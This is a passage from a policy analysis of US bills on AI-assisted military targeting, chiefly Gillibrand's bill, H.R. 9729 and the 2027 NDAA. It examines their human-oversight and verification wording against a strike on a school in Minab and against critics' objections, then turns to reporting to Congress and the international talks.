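A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It is probably the compromise between the two chambers, because it refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually records what their negotiators have agreed. On that date it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The AI provisions described here come from the earlier versions, and the negotiators may have changed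 or dropped them.

### Senior approval under Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill addresses decision support more clearly than the other proposals. It would classify AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions", including target recommendation, as high-consequence, along with autonomous weapons, some cyber operations and several other uses.

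Before the military could use a high-consequence application in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. Before approving it, the official would have to make sure that the department had tested the application realistically, reviewed its legality, documented its known limitations and the ways it can fail, trained its users, and set up logs that investigators could use later. The secretary of defense would tell the Armed Services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment of each category of application or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it.

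This approval covers the software rather than individual targets, so once an under secretary had signed, officers could run any number of targets a day through the system without another signature. The notice to Congress is also limited to the "initial operational deployment" of a category. US forces have used AI to recommend targets for years, so on a literal reading there may be no first deployment left to announce.

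A later section of the bill comes closer to describing a real check. Each application would need an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, trained in how it fails, able in practice to pause or override it, and given a procedure for sending doubtful outputs to someone else for review. They would also need access to the information behind a significant recommendation, "to the extent technically feasible". If the bill had applied to Minab, that access might have let a reviewer see how old the record was. But the bill would not have required anyone to look at that information, and the section sets no minimum review time or maximum workload.

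Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the bill was "ambitious" because of its broad framework for the military's future use of AI. Liang notes that the Senate committee left out the bill's ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it, separately or as part of another law, before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

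### The check against a non-AI source

The same deadline applies to the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), the only one of these proposals that would regulate the evidence behind each target. Don Beyer introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 16 July with fellow Democrats Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee and Republican Tom Barrett, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Axios wrote the next day, in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, that the NDAA was the most likely place for any such limits to pass.

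The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". During the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Where the purpose of the force is to kill, the Pentagon would have to provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".

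The second duty adds little, because the word "or" means that even a quick approval alone is enough to meet it. The third duty is new, and its value depends on a few words.

#### What the wording covers

Axios describes the third duty as a check against a non-AI source. The duty's wording is looser, since a source passes as long as AI did not generate all of it. An intercepted phone call would pass even if software had transcribed and translated it, because the speakers were people. So would a satellite photograph that software had drawn boxes on.

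A summary that a language model wrote from three human agents' reports is harder to classify, because the model wrote all of the text but the facts came from the agents. A careful reviewer would read the original reports, but one in a hurry could argue that the summary was enough.

The phrase "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous, because it might describe both the secondary source and the data, or only the data. If it describes only the data, another AI program could serve as the secondary source. The sponsors clearly don't intend this, but a few more words would rule it out.

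The bill seems to cover Maven, because its operative words apply to any use of force "involving" an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". But it doesn't define that term, though it defines artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, and the heading of the new section refers to weapons systems. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the bill does not cover software that recommends a target but never fires. A definition that names target recommendation, like the one in the House version of the NDAA, would settle the matter.

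#### Whether it would have caught the error in Minab

An old database entry made by people satisfies the bill's wording, because the bill sets no limit on the age of the evidence and does not require it to be independent of the record the recommendation was based on. The table shows how the wording applies to evidence that existed, or that staff could have obtained, before the strike on the school.

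| Evidence | Does it meet the wording? | Could it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The old record that labelled the building military | Yes, people made it | No, it contained the error |
| The analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site | Yes | It gave a reason to look again |
| A recent satellite image, read by an analyst | Yes | Very probably |
| The school's website | Yes | Yes |
| A program's alert that old and new images differ | Doubtful, since software wrote the alert | Yes, if somebody followed it up |

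The first and last rows pose problems. The record that caused the mistake would count as a check, while an automated comparison that could have revealed the mistake might not. A reviewer could avoid the second problem by opening the two images, but the first would remain.

Under a strict reading, the database entry might not count as a "secondary" source, because the software took the target from it. But a target folder or planning memo copied from the entry years earlier would still count, and a reviewer who compared the two would find that they agreed. So the rule would have caught the error only if the reviewer happened to choose a recent, independent source, which the law does not currently require.

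The voice check that Israeli officers described in Gaza would arguably also satisfy the bill, because a recording of a man speaking is not AI-generated and confirms something about the target. The bill does not define "verifies", and the check would fail only if the word means establishing that the person may lawfully be attacked.

Requiring recent evidence would greatly reduce errors about buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of the sites on a target list become schools, clinics or other civilian buildings each year. If every record is ten years old, about 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. If every target has been correctly checked against evidence less than 30 days old, the expected number is at most 0.16 per 1,000, or about one in 6,000. A human does the second check in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the age of the evidence.

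A stronger clause could require evidence of the building's current use, collected within a set number of days and not derived from the record that produced the recommendation. This could slow verification, because cloud or a shortage of satellites can delay a new image for longer than it takes to read one. The clause should also apply to targets that people propose. If a planner had copied the Minab entry without using AI, the children would have been in just as much danger, but the bill would not have required a second source.

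#### The exemption for missile defence

Missile defence is exempt because an incoming missile may leave no time for a second source. But the exemption covers any "United States missile defense system", whatever it is shooting at. One such system, Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Limiting the exemption to incoming weapons would still let crews fire quickly when they need to. The bill already exempts other defensive systems only when weapons are being used against the United States or its forces.

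### Objections to the new rules

The usual objection is that human checks slow forces down against opponents who don't use them. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues this about H.R. 9729. Its writers are Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what a machine has already found. They write that a click in those conditions may reassure the public but "may also become a ritual".

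Some would rather have commanders exercise judgement before an attack. A commander might let a weapon attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within a fixed area, with rules for when it must stop. This is sensible for tanks on a battlefield, but it does not help when a building's record is wrong, because the commander relies on the same record when setting the limits.

Wesley and Poynton also acknowledge that H.R. 9729 doesn't strictly require approval in the final seconds, and they want the strongest direct review for systems that operate in populated areas or select people as targets. They and the bill's sponsors may hold similar views on a target such as a walled compound next to a town. Staff can check such a target weeks ahead and again the day before, which takes work but need not delay the attack.

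Their best evidence is a comparison of accuracy by General John Murray, a former head of Army Futures Command. He said that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner after identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards as friend or foe, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Suppose software with that accuracy proposes 1,000 targets, of which 12 are wrong, and a soldier who is right 80% of the time must approve each one. If the soldier's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, only about 2 wrong targets get through, but the soldier also rejects about 198 of the 988 correct ones.

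H.R. 9729 treats deliberate and dynamic targets alike. One reason to write different rules for them is that a human check with the same error rate can be worthwhile in one case and not in the other. In a tank battle, a check that wrongly rejects a fifth of valid targets could get the crew killed, so it might not be worth having. When the target is a warehouse, a rejection can simply mean that somebody takes a second look the next day.

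The second objection is that nobody can define the check. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills comprehensively defines meaningful human control, though Kelly's comes closest by listing what commanders must be able to do and understand. But a law can regulate the conditions for human judgement without defining it. Congress could specify how old the evidence may be, whether it must be independent, who may reject a target, and how many targets one person may review in a shift. Officers can evade numerical rules, for example by leaving a folder open for ten minutes while they do something else, but an investigator can still check compliance with a number much more easily than with a standard such as "appropriate".

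Others object that the duties already exist. The law of war requires feasible verification, the Pentagon's directive requires human judgement, and, as a CNN story carried by KTVZ explains, commanders are already responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences. These duties applied on 28 February. According to CNN's later reporting, officers approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence needed another check, so the general duty was not enough to prevent the approvals.

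Unlike the general duty, a statute would survive a rewrite of the directive and could require records that show whether anyone had done the check. H.R. 9729 would survive a rewrite and, by its own terms, supplements the directive without replacing it, but it does much less about records. Officers who ignored one warning could also ignore a new rule unless the software kept unverified targets off the list, and none of the proposals clearly requires that.

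### What Congress is told and what critics want to know

Existing reports to Congress follow the same division as the directive. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lawmakers may not learn from any of this how long anyone spent examining a target that Maven recommended.

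At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks and other officials whether AI was used in targeting decisions in Iran and how far people were involved before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. Officials' usual public answer is that humans make the decisions, which does not explain how far they are involved before a strike.

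Just Security asks how much time, information and independence people need to be an effective safeguard, and whether anyone can exercise judgement over hundreds of recommendations on a tight schedule. Answering these questions would require at least three figures: the time reviewers spend on each target, the share of targets they reject, and the share of errors they miss. Review times and rejection rates are of little use in judging the safeguard unless the share of missed errors is also known.

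None of the provisions that Just Security describes would require the Pentagon to send Congress all three. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest on error rates, because it would let the secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. The records required by the Senate's NDAA might let an inspector work out rejection rates. According to Just Security, most of the bills would track technical failures, but few would specifically track civilian harm or overreliance on the software. It also found nothing in them that addresses the pace and scale of operations, the concern witnesses raised in Congress in September.

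H.R. 9729 requires one report, due a year after enactment, on the procedures adopted and on how far they had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. It does not require a count of the mistakes that the second source had exposed, though one more line in the bill would add this. Without that count, Congress would have information about the check's main drawback but not its benefit, which would be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the rule beyond its five years.

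The military has good reason to keep some of these figures secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how to get decoys past reviewers. It could still give the committees classified totals for each command. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, called for robust safeguards in the 2027 NDAA.

### The international talks

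States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had a mandate to draw up elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

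Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons designed to attack people, and would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. For decision support, the ICRC has concentrated on how existing law applies.

The conference's mandate on autonomous weapons would not naturally extend to Maven or Lavender. It concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and states that use recommendation software can say that a person always intervenes. A government could accept a complete ban on autonomous weapons and still spend 20 seconds approving each target that software recommends.

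Separate UN discussions on military AI, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its June briefing, do include decision support, but they are exchanges of views with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The duty to do everything feasible to verify the target is still the international rule that most directly governs a hurried approval. States have not agreed on what that duty means when software supplies the targets.
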